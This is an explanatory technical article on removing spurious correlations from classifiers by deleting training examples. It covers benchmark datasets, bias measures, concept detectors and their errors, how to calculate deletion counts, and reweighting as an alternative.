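# Debiasing a classifier by deleting training examples that carry a spurious concept: how many to delete and how to read the trade-off curve

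## What a spurious concept is and how deleting data is meant to help

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, and it learns to do this from training examples labeled with the right class. Debiasing by deletion means removing some of these examples and retraining, so that the new classifier relies less on a spurious concept, which is a property that correlates with the label in the training data but won't elsewhere. In the usual example, a classifier has to sort photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds, and nearly all the waterbirds in its training set appear in front of water, so it tends to misclassify a gull in a forest as a landbird.

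Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, deliberately built this case in a dataset called Waterbirds. They cut birds out of one photograph collection and pasted them onto backgrounds from another, so that 95% of the waterbirds had ocean or lake behind them and 95% of the landbirds had forest. An image network trained on it in the ordinary way reached 97.3% average accuracy on new images, but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

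### The terms

A *concept* is a property of an input that a person can name, such as "water background" or "mentions food". A *core feature* is a property that determines the label; in Waterbirds, it is the bird itself. A concept is *spurious* when it predicts the label in the training data for reasons that will not hold where people use the classifier. Whether a concept is spurious therefore depends on the use, and water behind the bird might be a good clue for somebody sorting photographs from a single nature reserve.

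A *group* is the set of all examples that share one label and one concept value. Waterbirds has four, and LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, list their sizes in the training set:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

Landbirds on land and waterbirds on water are the *majority groups*, because their labels and concepts follow the overall correlation. The 240 images of landbirds on water and waterbirds on land form the *minority groups*.

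A *confounded example* is a training example that has both the spurious concept and the label it usually goes with, and that leads the model to use the concept in place of the core feature. If the concept is "water background", the 1,057 waterbirds on water are only candidates, because a confounded example must also have that effect on the model. The model may learn more about gulls than about lakes from a photo in which a gull fills the frame, even if some of the lake is visible.

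### Why standard training favours the concept

Standard training, also called *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), adjusts a model to minimise its average loss over all training examples. The loss is a number that grows as the prediction gets further from the label. Every example counts equally, so a group counts in proportion to its size. On Waterbirds, a rule that uses only the background (water means waterbird, land means landbird) is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the set, so a model could get all of them wrong and lose only about 1.2 percentage points of average training accuracy.

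Large networks learn to classify those training images correctly. The network that scored 60.0% on its worst group at test time had 100% training accuracy in every group. It probably memorised the images that break the correlation. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, found that a fully trained network classifies the examples that follow the correlation by a shared rule and fits the rest individually. When Kumar applied a fixed perturbation to the inputs, predictions flipped far more often on the examples that break the correlation. The final training loss therefore does not show this problem.

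A network can use the background even when the bird itself would always give the right label. The common explanation is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple features first and rely on them afterwards. A patch of blue texture is simpler than the shape of a bill. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, observed this on Waterbirds. Every few epochs (passes through the training data), they showed their network landbirds on land as full images, as birds alone and as backgrounds alone. The network's raw scores for the backgrounds settled much sooner than its scores for the birds.

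The bias can be extreme. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained networks on pairs of images joined together. Images in one class combined a handwritten 0 with a car, and images in the other combined a handwritten 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to give the label. The networks' predictions depended only on the digit, and replacing the vehicle did not change them. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), however, analyzed the same task and found networks that do use the vehicle half.

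The strength of a spurious concept's correlation with the label also affects how much it interferes with learning. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained small networks on strings of bits. One logical function, the core function, always gave the label, and a simpler spurious function agreed with it at a rate they could set. Networks learned the core function more slowly when the spurious function was simpler or the correlation was stronger. Below a threshold correlation, they learned it at close to the normal speed, but above the threshold the time needed rose abruptly. If real data behave the same way, the first deletions from a very skewed dataset might achieve little and later ones much more. Qiu and colleagues also found that networks tend to learn the simpler feature first but sometimes learn the core and spurious features at the same time.

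*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression to explain when a network moves from the shortcut to the core feature. A model's total length is the number of bits needed to describe it, plus the bits lost per example to imperfect prediction multiplied by the number of examples. The model with the lowest total is favoured. A background rule takes few bits to describe but loses some on every example. A bird rule takes more bits to describe, so its total is lower only when there are enough examples for its better predictions to make up the difference. In tests on coloured digits, networks switched features as this calculation predicts. The account implies that deletion has two opposing effects. Removing confounded examples makes the shortcut a worse predictor, but it also leaves fewer examples over which the core feature's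 better predictions can offset its longer description.

Larger models have not reliably solved the problem. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 public models that match images to text. The number of parameters correlated at 0.68 with accuracy on ImageNet, a general image benchmark, but at only 0.05 with worst-group accuracy on a car dataset where both the background and a nearby object are spurious. Training set size correlated at 0.41 with that worst-group accuracy. Models trained on one curated dataset averaged 78.7% on the worst group, against 54.1% for models trained on an uncurated dataset of similar size. These averages mix different architectures, so curation may not explain the whole gap, but they make the training data a sensible place to intervene.

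### The benchmark datasets

Most of the evidence on deletion comes from four classification tasks. Sagawa and colleagues defined the groups for Waterbirds, hair colour in CelebA (a collection of celebrity faces), and MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. The fourth task, age classification, also uses CelebA faces. For *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection* (2024), Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues subsampled its training set to produce a 4:1 skew.

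| Dataset | Label | Spurious concept | Skew in the training data | Minority examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land background | 95% of each class on the matching background | 56 waterbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water |
| CelebA hair colour | blond or not | gender | 94% of blond faces are women's | 1,387 blond men |
| CelebA age | young or old | gender | young women and old men outnumber the rest 4 to 1 | about 10,000 of 50,000 |
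| MultiNLI | entailment, contradiction or neither | *nobody*, *no*, *never* or *nothing* in the second sentence | 76% of pairs with such a word are contradictions, against 30% of pairs without | 1,521 entailments and 1,992 "neither" pairs with such a word |

The hair-colour task is less symmetrical than the others. Faces that are not blond divide almost evenly, with 71,629 women and 66,874 men. Non-blond women are the largest group in the dataset, but they count as a minority group because they go against the correlation between being a woman and being blond. Minority groups in this sense are usually small, but they don't have to be. Some of the labels in Waterbirds are wrong, as LaBonte and colleagues note, and even a few wrong labels matter in a group of 56 examples.

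### The measures

*Average accuracy* is the share of test examples that the classifier gets right. Researchers compute it in two ways for Waterbirds, whose test set puts half of each class on each background. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's test accuracy by its share of the skewed training set. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) uses the plain average over the test images. The weighted version gives a biased model a higher score.

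*Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst:

worst-group accuracy = minimum over all groups *g* of (accuracy on *g*)

Worst-group accuracy can be based on few images. CelebA's test set has 180 blond men, so a score of 90% on them has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Baselines also differ between studies. For standard training on Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues report 60.0%, Jain and colleagues 57.9%, and Roder and Schweighofer 74.9%, using different networks and stopping rules. A gain from deletion is therefore meaningful only when compared with a baseline from the same experiment.

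Worst-group accuracy shows that a classifier fails somewhere, but it does not show whether the concept is responsible. *Bias@C* addresses that. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, devised it for text classifiers that had learned, for example, to treat restaurant reviews mentioning food as positive. For each label *i*, let Δᵢ be the accuracy on examples of that label that carry the concept, minus the accuracy on examples of that label that do not. With two classes, 0 and 1,

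Bias@C = Δ₁ − Δ₀

A positive Bias@C means the concept pushes predictions towards class 1, and a negative value means it pushes them towards class 0. For example, Zhou and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on unaltered film reviews and measured a Bias@C of 12.07 points for the concept "music", with accuracy around 90%.

Two older measures come from research on fairness, where the concept is a protected attribute such as sex. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, define both:

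- *Demographic parity* holds when the classifier predicts class 1 equally often with and without the attribute.
- *Equalised odds* holds when the true positive rate and the false positive rate are each the same with and without the attribute.

Bias@C is closely related to equalised odds. For two classes, it equals the gap in true positive rates plus the gap in false positive rates. Bias@C is therefore zero whenever equalised odds holds, but it can also be zero when the two gaps cancel.

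The invented accuracies below, for three bird classifiers, show how the measures come apart. Class 1 is "waterbird" and the concept is "water background".

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 96% | 90% | 70% |
| Waterbirds on land | 60% | 84% | 90% |
| Landbirds on water | 78% | 88% | 70% |
| Landbirds on land | 99% | 94% | 90% |
| **Worst-group accuracy** | 60% | 84% | 70% |
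| **Bias@C (points)** | 57 | 12 | 0 |
| **Average, weighted by training share** | 97.1% | 92.8% | 84.8% |
| **Average, groups weighted equally** | 83.3% | 89.0% | 80.0% |

For Model A, Δ₁ is 96 − 60 = 36 and Δ₀ is 78 − 99 = −21, so Bias@C is 36 − (−21) = 57 points. Model B might be the same classifier after a successful round of deletion. Its average accuracy either fell by 4 points or rose by nearly 6, depending on the weighting. Model C has a Bias@C of zero because water lowers its accuracy on both kinds of bird by the same 20 points. It is still a poor classifier, so Bias@C should be reported with an accuracy figure.

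### The procedure

Deletion works on the correlation itself. In Waterbirds, 85% of the training images with a water background show waterbirds. Take out 500 of the 1,057 waterbirds on water and the figure drops to 75%, so a rule based on the water earns less and the bird has to account for more of the labels. The method has five steps:

1. **Score** every training example, either by how strongly it carries the concept or by how much it appears to contribute to the bias.
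2. **Rank** the examples by that score.
3. **Delete** the *k* examples at the top of the ranking.
4. **Retrain** the classifier on what remains, with the same settings as before.
5. **Measure** average accuracy, worst-group accuracy and Bias@C on held-out examples whose labels and concepts are known.

Repeating steps 3 to 5 for several values of *k* gives a removal curve, a plot of accuracy and bias against the number deleted.

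The steps don't specify which examples to delete or how many. Deleting the wrong ones can greatly reduce worst-group accuracy. When Roder and Schweighofer trained on Waterbirds without its 240 minority images, 5% of the data, worst-group accuracy under standard training fell from 74.9% to 33.4%. Deleting too many leaves little data to train on. Group-balanced subsampling, which cuts every group down to the size of the smallest, removes the correlation completely, but on Waterbirds it would keep only 224 of the 4,795 training images.

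## Finding the training examples that carry the concept

Deletion starts with a *concept score*, which measures how strongly each training example carries the concept. Waterbirds comes with this information because its makers pasted in the backgrounds themselves, but most datasets include only the label. Someone with 50,000 restaurant reviews may know which are positive without knowing which mention food.

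### Labels from people and from language models

Sometimes the dataset already records information that identifies the concept. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used microscope images of tissue. The images' colouring depends on the hospital that supplied them, so the hospital's name works as a concept label. Otherwise people have to label the examples by eye, and they make mistakes. Delzer and Bender warn that CelebA's labels for facial attributes are inconsistent and partly wrong. Yes-or-no labels also hide differences of degree. In one of Delzer and Bender's synthetic datasets, background brightness runs from 0 to 1 and anything below 0.5 counts as dark, so backgrounds at 0.49 and 0.51 get opposite labels.

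Language models can do the same work more cheaply. To choose the concepts, Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 which concepts each text contained, kept the most frequent, and picked those that should have no bearing on the class label. To label the texts, they gave the model instructions, five worked examples and the list of candidate concepts, and ran it twice on every text. They kept only the concept labels on which both runs agreed.

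As a quality check, GPT-3.5 relabeled the concept "service" in CeBaB, a set of restaurant reviews with human concept labels. It matched the gold labels 90.4% of the time, while five human annotators agreed with each other 92.9% of the time on average. The two figures measure slightly different things, but they suggest that the model was nearly as reliable as a person on this concept. Much stronger models exist now, but some of the disagreement is probably about what counts as mentioning service, which a better model can't settle. The check also covers only one concept, and its accuracy figure doesn't separate missed mentions from false alarms.

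Yes-or-no labels don't rank the texts either. Someone who wants to delete 300 of 1,800 labeled texts has to pick them at random or find another score to rank them by.

### Concept activation vectors

A *concept activation vector* provides a graded score. It is a direction in a model's activations, the numbers that one of its layers computes for an input. The method relies on the model representing different expressions of a concept in similar ways. Zhou and colleagues saw this in a language model trained on shoe reviews, where the internal vectors for words associated with size, such as "small" and "sizing", clustered together. Finding and using the direction takes five steps:

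1. Collect examples with the concept and examples without it.
2. Run them through the trained classifier and record the activations at one layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier, or *probe*, that tells the two sets of activations apart. Its weights form the concept activation vector, **h**.
4. Project every training example onto the vector. If **a**(x) is the list of activations for example x, the score is s(x) = **h** · **a**(x), meaning that each activation is multiplied by its weight and the products are added up.
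5. Set a threshold, and treat the examples above it as carrying the concept.

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) repeats these steps with human corrections. People inspect the highest-scoring examples, correct their labels and refit the vector. This can improve on the original human labels. Among skin photographs scored for rulers and chest X-rays scored for pacemakers, the top-scoring images not labeled as having the object turned out to contain it.

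The choice of layer matters because early layers of an image network tend to represent simple properties such as colour, while later ones represent objects. In the same experiments, vectors from layers near the output could detect pacemakers, but those from earlier layers could not. Testing vectors from different layers on held-out labeled examples can show which layer to use. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen example with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it.

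Labeled examples can also be used to set the threshold, because they show how many errors each cut-off would produce. If there are too few labeled examples, the threshold can be based on an estimate of how common the concept is. If the plan is to delete the *k* highest-scoring examples with a given label, *k* determines the threshold.

A simpler alternative to the probe in step 3 is to subtract the average activations without the concept from the average activations with it. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods by inserting artifacts such as timestamps into images and taking the resulting change in activations as the true concept direction. The difference of averages was much closer to this direction than the probe's weights were. A probe's weights also respond to unrelated signals, or distractors, if this helps to separate the two sets.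 But the probe was better at separating images with the concept from images without it, and *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* uses probes for retrieval for this reason. Ranking examples depends on this separation, which must come from the concept rather than from distractors.

A vector fitted on one dataset may not work on another. Schröder, Schulz and Hammer fitted vectors for gender and other attributes in *Evaluating Concept Discovery Methods for Sensitive Attributes in Language Models*. They measured F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged examples that have the concept) with recall (the share of examples with the concept that get flagged). On a set of biographies, F1 for gender was 0.91 when the vector came from the same dataset and 0.45 when it came from other datasets. On a set of online comments, most of which had no identity label, F1 averaged only 0.38 across the attributes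 even when the vectors came from the same dataset. The examples in step 1 should therefore come from the dataset that needs pruning, and a rare concept may need many of them.

### When the probe learns the label instead

A probe for "water background" can be right on 95% of the Waterbirds training images without detecting the background at all. If it predicted "water" for every waterbird and "land" for every landbird, it would fail only on the minority images, where the bird and background don't match. Its scores would then measure how much each image looks like a waterbird, which doesn't help decide which waterbirds to delete.

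Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe will use label features even when it doesn't need them. They assume conditions that should favour a clean probe:

- The activations divide neatly into concept features, which change when the concept changes, and label features, which do not.
- The concept features alone are enough for a linear probe to separate the examples perfectly.
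- Among the examples closest to that clean probe's boundary, the label features also separate those with the concept from those without. This is how the correlation enters the proof.
- The activations are fixed and centred on zero, and training maximises the probe's *margin*, the distance from its boundary to the nearest example.

A small invented case shows why training doesn't produce the clean probe, which uses only the concept feature. Each example has one concept feature and one label feature, in that order. Two typical examples, one with the concept and one without, sit at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Two exceptions sit at (3, −1) and (−3, 1). The clean probe and a probe that weights both features equally each classify all four correctly, but the clean probe has a margin of 1 and the mixed probe has a margin of 2/√2, or about 1.41. Using the label feature moves the typical examples further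 from the boundary and the exceptions closer, but the exceptions started far enough away that the margin still grows. Training therefore produces the mixed probe, although it is no more accurate.

The paper's proof applies the same argument to the general case. Adding a little weight on the label features to the clean probe increases the margin, so the weight on those features is not zero. The proof does not determine how large that weight is.

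The experiments suggest that it can be large. Kumar and colleagues used three real text tasks, each with a concept that they could correlate with the label to different degrees:

| Task | Concept |
|---|---|
| Does one sentence contradict another (MultiNLI)? | negation words |
| Does a tweet mention another user? | author's gender |
| Is a tweet's sentiment positive? | author's race |

They first trained a classifier only on examples with the same concept value, so the concept could not help it predict the label. Then they repeatedly fitted a probe for the concept and erased the probe's direction from the activations. If the probes had found only the concept, this should not have reduced the classifier's accuracy. Instead, accuracy on MultiNLI fell to chance whenever concept and label were correlated, and accuracy on the two Twitter tasks fell below 60%.

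They also built a synthetic task in which the label was whether a sentence contained a number word and the concept was the sentence's length. Accuracy eventually fell to chance at every level of correlation between the two. Enough rounds of erasing can destroy everything in the activations, so that result alone proves little, but accuracy fell faster when the correlation was stronger. Erasing directions with a probe is harsher than using it to rank examples, so the size of the damage may not carry over to ranking.

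The effect on a ranking is easiest to calculate for the difference of averages. Assume that an image's activations are the sum of a background part, a bird part and some noise. In Waterbirds, 85.2% of the images with a water background show waterbirds, against 1.6% of those with a land background. Subtracting one average from the other gives

concept vector = (water − land) + 0.84 × (waterbird − landbird)

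If those two directions are perpendicular and equally long, and a typical landbird on land scores 0, the other typical scores are:

| Image | Score |
|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 1.84 |
| Landbird on water | 1.00 |
| Waterbird on land | 0.84 |

This ranking can be wrong among waterbirds because some look more like waterbirds than others. For example, a gull that fills the frame has stronger bird features than a half-hidden duck. If that gap is more than about 1.2 times the difference between a typical waterbird and a typical landbird, the gull ranks higher even when it is on grass and the duck is on a lake. A high score may then mean only that the image is typical of its class.

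The remedy is to fit the vector on images from a single label. Kumar and colleagues train their clean reference probes this way, and Delzer and Bender recommend it for concept activation vectors. If we use only waterbirds, both averages contain 100% waterbirds, so the factor of 0.84 becomes zero. But the images with and without the concept should otherwise be alike. If most of the waterbirds on land were ducks and most of those on water were gulls, the vector would partly separate ducks from gulls.

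Fitting within one label also leaves less data. Waterbirds has only 56 images of waterbirds on land, so it may be better to use the landbirds, which have 184 images on water. Delzer and Bender tested even scarcer data, with 8 training images in each of the smallest groups. If every waterbird were on water and every landbird on land, neither label would have images on both backgrounds, and the contrasting examples would have to come from elsewhere.

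The vector can also pick up other concepts. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) adjusts a set of concept vectors to make them closer to perpendicular. In its test on CelebA, 40% of blond faces and 0.5% of the others had an artificial timestamp. The adjusted vector located the timestamp within the image more precisely than the original vector did.

Even an accurate concept score doesn't show that the model relies on the concept. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) examined a skin-cancer classifier trained on images without a certain microscope artifact, then tested it on images in which the artifact was correlated with the melanoma label. As that correlation was raised from 0.30 to 0.94, the probe assigned the artifact up to 12% of the total importance, although the classifier could not have learned to use it. The paper's own method, which accounts for all the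 concepts and the label together, gave the artifact less than 1%. The probe had correctly detected the artifact in the images, but not whether the classifier used it. A concept score can therefore find candidates for deletion, but their effect on the model needs a separate estimate.

### Grouping examples when nobody has named the concept

A biased classifier can help reveal a concept that nobody has thought of. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) found that a network trained in the standard way grouped faces by gender in its activations, although it was trained without gender labels.

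*Spectral Relevance Analysis*, or SpRAy, groups examples by how the classifier reached its decisions. It computes a heatmap for each image showing how much each pixel contributed to the output, then clusters similar heatmaps. A person inspects each cluster to see what its images have in common. Delzer and Bender illustrate this with handwritten zeros, half of them red. The zeros formed two clusters, one where the classifier relied on colour and one where it relied on shape.

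Pixel heatmaps work best when the concept always appears in the same place. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues used them to group skin photographs with a black circular border from the microscope, but photographs with rulers remained scattered. The ruler photographs formed a cluster when they used contributions from a deeper layer instead of pixels. A person still has to judge each cluster, because an unusual one may reflect a rare but valid reason for a decision. In Delzer and Bender's comparison, SpRAy performed poorly on complex concepts and very small groups. Gender in CelebA was hard for both reasons, and it is complex because the network has to infer it from several features at once.

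Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, need no inspection. They average the activations of each class and check whether any example lies closer to another class's average than to its own. A waterbird on land may lie closer to the average landbird, which marks it as a minority example. They prove that this works for a simple model with two classes. Let ρ be the share of examples that follow the correlation, and let B be the strength of the spurious feature relative to the core feature. The rule separates the groups perfectly when

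(2ρ − 1) × B² > 1

B has to exceed only 1.05 when ρ = 0.95, as in Waterbirds, but 1.29 when ρ = 0.80. Below the required strength, the rule finds no minority examples, so an empty result doesn't rule out a spurious concept in the data.

Another shortcut is to treat the examples that a standard classifier gets wrong as the minority group. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) points out that wrong labels and corrupted images also cause errors, so this group can include examples that don't belong to the minority. Jain and colleagues instead split validation examples by the main patterns in their attribution scores, which estimate how each training example affects the model's output.

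Vision-language models, which describe images in words, can suggest names for unknown concepts. *S²COPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) trained one to write descriptions that distinguish an image from others. On skin photographs, it produced phrases such as "green circular patch" for the coloured calibration patches that appear beside many benign lesions, although nobody had told the model about them. The researchers then used existing labels for the patches, however, to choose which groups of phrases to filter on.

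### What detector errors do to the deletion

All these methods make mistakes, and even fairly accurate ones can still leave much of the correlation in place. In a hypothetical dataset, 1,800 of the 5,000 positive texts carry the concept, as do 200 negative texts, so 90% of the texts with the concept are positive.

Suppose a detector has 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, meaning that it wrongly flags 5% of the texts without the concept. It is right on 4,480 of the 5,000 positive texts, or 89.6%, close to GPT-3.5's accuracy on "service". Someone now deletes every positive text that it flags:

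| | Before | Deleted | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, with the concept | 1,800 | 1,440 | 360 |
| Positive, without the concept | 3,200 | 160 | 3,040 |
| Negative, with the concept | 200 | 0 | 200 |

The detector flags 1,600 texts, of which 160 lack the concept, and misses 360 that have it. After the flagged texts are deleted, 560 texts with the concept remain, and 360 of them (64%) are labeled positive. A perfect detector would have left no positive texts with the concept. Deleting the 160 wrongly flagged texts doesn't affect the 64%, but it removes ordinary positive examples from the training set.

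The detector can't reveal the problem. All the positive texts it flagged have been deleted, so if it were run on the remaining data, it would find the concept only in negative texts. A person has to check a random sample of the remaining positive texts by hand. Of these 3,400 texts, 10.6% carry the concept, so a sample of 200 should contain about 21 that do.

False positives become a bigger problem when the concept is rare. If only 180 of the 5,000 positive texts carried it, the same detector would correctly flag 144 and wrongly flag 241, so most of the deleted texts would not carry the concept. The errors may also be systematic. A probe that has partly learned the label will tend to flag the most typical positive texts and miss the unusual ones, and its recall may differ between positive and negative texts.

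Other debiasing methods are also sensitive to these errors. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) reviews studies of three methods that use group labels, including retraining only a network's last layer, and reports that some kinds of labeling error can undo the methods' fairness guarantees.

In a real case, Xiang and colleagues set their threshold so that the share of flagged photographs matched the share of descriptions that mentioned a patch. They then deleted the 6,463 flagged photographs and retrained a linear classifier. The flagging had a precision of 95.5% and a recall of 83.4%, both better than in many of the tests above. These rates imply that about 6,170 of the deleted photographs had a patch and 290 did not, while about 1,230 with a patch stayed in the training set.

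To measure the bias, they inserted patches into photographs of malignant lesions that the classifier had labelled correctly. This changed the prediction to "benign" for 74.9% of the photographs before the deletion and 59.9% after it. Some of the remaining bias may come from patched photographs that the detector missed. Their patch labels came from a collection that contains only benign lesions, so every missed photograph still trained the classifier to associate patches with benign lesions.

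## Calculating how many deletions make the concept uninformative

The perfect detector in the last example would have led to too many deletions. If all 1,800 positive texts with the concept were deleted, the only remaining texts with the concept would be the 200 negative ones, and a classifier could learn that the concept means "negative". The right number is below 1,800, and you can make a first estimate from just four counts, without training a model.

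### The two-by-two table

Suppose the 10,000 texts are reviews and the concept is "mentions food":

| | Positive | Negative | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions food | 1,800 | 200 | 90% |
| Does not mention food | 3,200 | 4,800 | 40% |

Write the counts as n₁₁ = 1,800, n₁₀ = 200, n₀₁ = 3,200 and n₀₀ = 4,800. The first index stands for the concept and the second for the label, with 1 for "present" or "positive". The concept tells a classifier nothing about the label when the share of positive reviews is the same in both rows. This is the case when the ratio of positive to negative is the same:

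n₁₁ / n₁₀ = n₀₁ / n₀₀, or equivalently n₁₁ · n₀₀ = n₁₀ · n₀₁

In the example, the left side of the second equation is 8,640,000 and the right side is 640,000, so there are too many positive food reviews. Deleting *k* of them restores the balance when (n₁₁ − k) · n₀₀ = n₁₀ · n₀₁, which gives

k = n₁₁ − n₁₀ · n₀₁ / n₀₀ = 1,800 − 200 × 3,200 / 4,800 ≈ 1,667

That leaves 133 positive and 200 negative food reviews, so 40% of reviews are positive whether or not they mention food. The 1,667 deletions are the fewest that achieve this. Deleting negative reviews that don't mention food would also work but would take 4,444 deletions, and any mixture of the two takes more than 1,667.

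The deletions have very uneven effects. The first 1,000 only reduce the share of positive food reviews from 90% to 80%, and the next 667 take it from 80% to 40%. Another 133 would take it to zero. To reach any chosen share *p*, the number of deletions is

k = n₁₁ − n₁₀ · p / (1 − p)

Small errors in the counts therefore matter most near the target. A detector that misses some food reviews, as in the previous section, can easily leave the true share well above or below 40%.

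### Four targets and what they assume

Independence is one of several possible targets. The table compares four of them:

| Target | Deletions | Food reviews left (positive / negative) | Other reviews left (positive / negative) | Share positive with / without food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal labels within the concept | 1,600 | 200 / 200 | 3,200 / 4,800 | 50% / 40% |
| Independence | 1,667 | 133 / 200 | 3,200 / 4,800 | 40% / 40% |
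| No examples with the concept | 2,000 | 0 / 0 | 3,200 / 4,800 | none / 40% |
| Four equal groups | 9,200 | 200 / 200 | 200 / 200 | 50% / 50% |

*Independence* suits a deployment where food reviews are as likely to be positive as any others, and where the reviews within each of the four groups are like those in training. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, call this a correlation shift, in which only the relationship between concept and label changes. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) also considers datasets that differ only in this relationship. The best model for one of these datasets can do worse on another than a guess that ignores the input, so the paper's method targets the dataset in which concept and label are independent.

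*Equal labels within the concept* is the target Zhou and colleagues used when they deleted texts. Here it reduces the correlation from 0.40 to 0.04, but not to zero, because half of the food reviews are positive and only 40% of the others are. This target would be exactly right only if the same difference existed at deployment. If the reviews that don't mention food were evenly split between positive and negative, this target would be the same as independence.

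*Four equal groups* fits a deployment where all four combinations are equally common, or a user who cares equally about each of them. It deletes far more examples than independence requires, because balancing the labels within each row is enough. Keeping 200 food reviews and 3,200 other reviews of each label takes 3,200 deletions instead of 9,200, and both rows are still 50% positive. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) balances its data this way. On Waterbirds, balancing within rows would keep 480 images, compared with 224 for four equal groups.

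*Deleting every example with the concept* makes sense only if the concept won't appear at deployment or the model can handle it anyway. The deletion removes the evidence for the shortcut, but also the 200 negative food reviews, which are the evidence against it. Joshi and colleagues ran the reverse experiment on MultiNLI, training a language model only on examples with a certain property, with balanced labels, and testing it on examples without that property. When the property was "!!" at the end of the second sentence, accuracy hardly changed. When it was high word overlap between the two sentences, the model did poorly on pairs with little overlap, especially when one sentence followed from the other. Those pairs often required general knowledge that the training pairs did not.

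Deleting from a single cell also changes how common each label is. Reaching independence lowers the share of positive reviews from 50% to 40%, so the classifier may predict "positive" too rarely if the deployment data are evenly split. For Waterbirds, the formula gives 1,057 − 184 × 56 / 3,498, or about 1,054 deletions, which leaves three waterbirds on water. The background would then be almost uninformative about the type of bird, but only 59 of the remaining 3,741 images would show waterbirds, and a classifier that always predicted "landbird" would be right on 98% of them. For a dataset this skewed, the deletion target has to account for the balance of labels as well as their relationship with the concept.

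### The equivalent weights

Reweighting can produce independence without changing how common the labels or the concept are. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, worked out the weights for problems such as hiring, where the concept is a protected attribute. If concept *c* and label *y* were independent, the share of examples with both would be P(c) · P(y). The actual share is P(c, y), so each example gets the ratio of the two as its weight:

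w(c, y) = P(c) · P(y) / P(c, y)

In the example, 20% of the reviews mention food and 50% are positive:

| Group | Count | Share if independent | Actual share | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, food | 1,800 | 10% | 18% | 0.56 | 1,000 |
| Negative, food | 200 | 10% | 2% | 5.00 | 1,000 |
| Positive, no food | 3,200 | 40% | 32% | 1.25 | 4,000 |
| Negative, no food | 4,800 | 40% | 48% | 0.83 | 4,000 |

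Training then multiplies each review's loss by its weight. The software library AIF360 includes a ready-made implementation.

*Causally motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (2021) proves that the expected weighted loss on the skewed data equals the ordinary loss on data where concept and label are independent. The proof and the independence target both rely on the examples within each group staying the same. The weights are also based on positive reviews being as common at deployment as in training. Kamiran and Calders wanted to keep the proportion of positives the same because some decisions have a fixed capacity. For example, a bank can make only so many loans.

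Deletion alone could match the weighted table only by cutting the dataset to 2,000 reviews, because the 200 negative food reviews would have to make up 10% of it. For learning methods that can't use weights, Kamiran and Calders delete examples from the two groups that are too large and duplicate examples in the two that are too small. Here, that would mean deleting 800 examples from each oversized group and adding 800 copies to each undersized one. They calculate these numbers first, then separately choose the examples at random or from a ranking.

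Unequal weights make the results noisier, because a few examples have a large influence. The usual measure is the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted examples that would give an average with the same amount of noise:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 10,000² / 13,889 ≈ 7,200

This assumes that the loss varies about as much in each group. By this measure, reweighting loses more data than deleting 1,667 reviews, which leaves 8,333. Among the food reviews alone, though, the effective sample size is 720 after reweighting, compared with 333 reviews after deletion. Neither method adds negative food reviews, and giving the existing 200 a weight of 5 means that a wrong label among them does five times as much damage. The calculation also describes averages, so it doesn't guarantee that a large network will respond to the weights in the same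 way.

### When the table is balanced but the model is still biased

The table includes only the concept and the label, but the model learns from everything in the input. Schrouff and colleagues showed how much this can matter using handwritten digits with a strip of red or blue noise at the top. The network had to tell whether the digit was smaller or larger than five. They tested it on images where the concept and the label were unrelated:

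| Training data | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise colour correlated with the label | 72% | 38% |
| Balanced | 88% | 84% |
| Balanced, with a second spurious concept | 65% | 56% |
| Balanced, with noise colour partly determined by the label | 67% | 0% |

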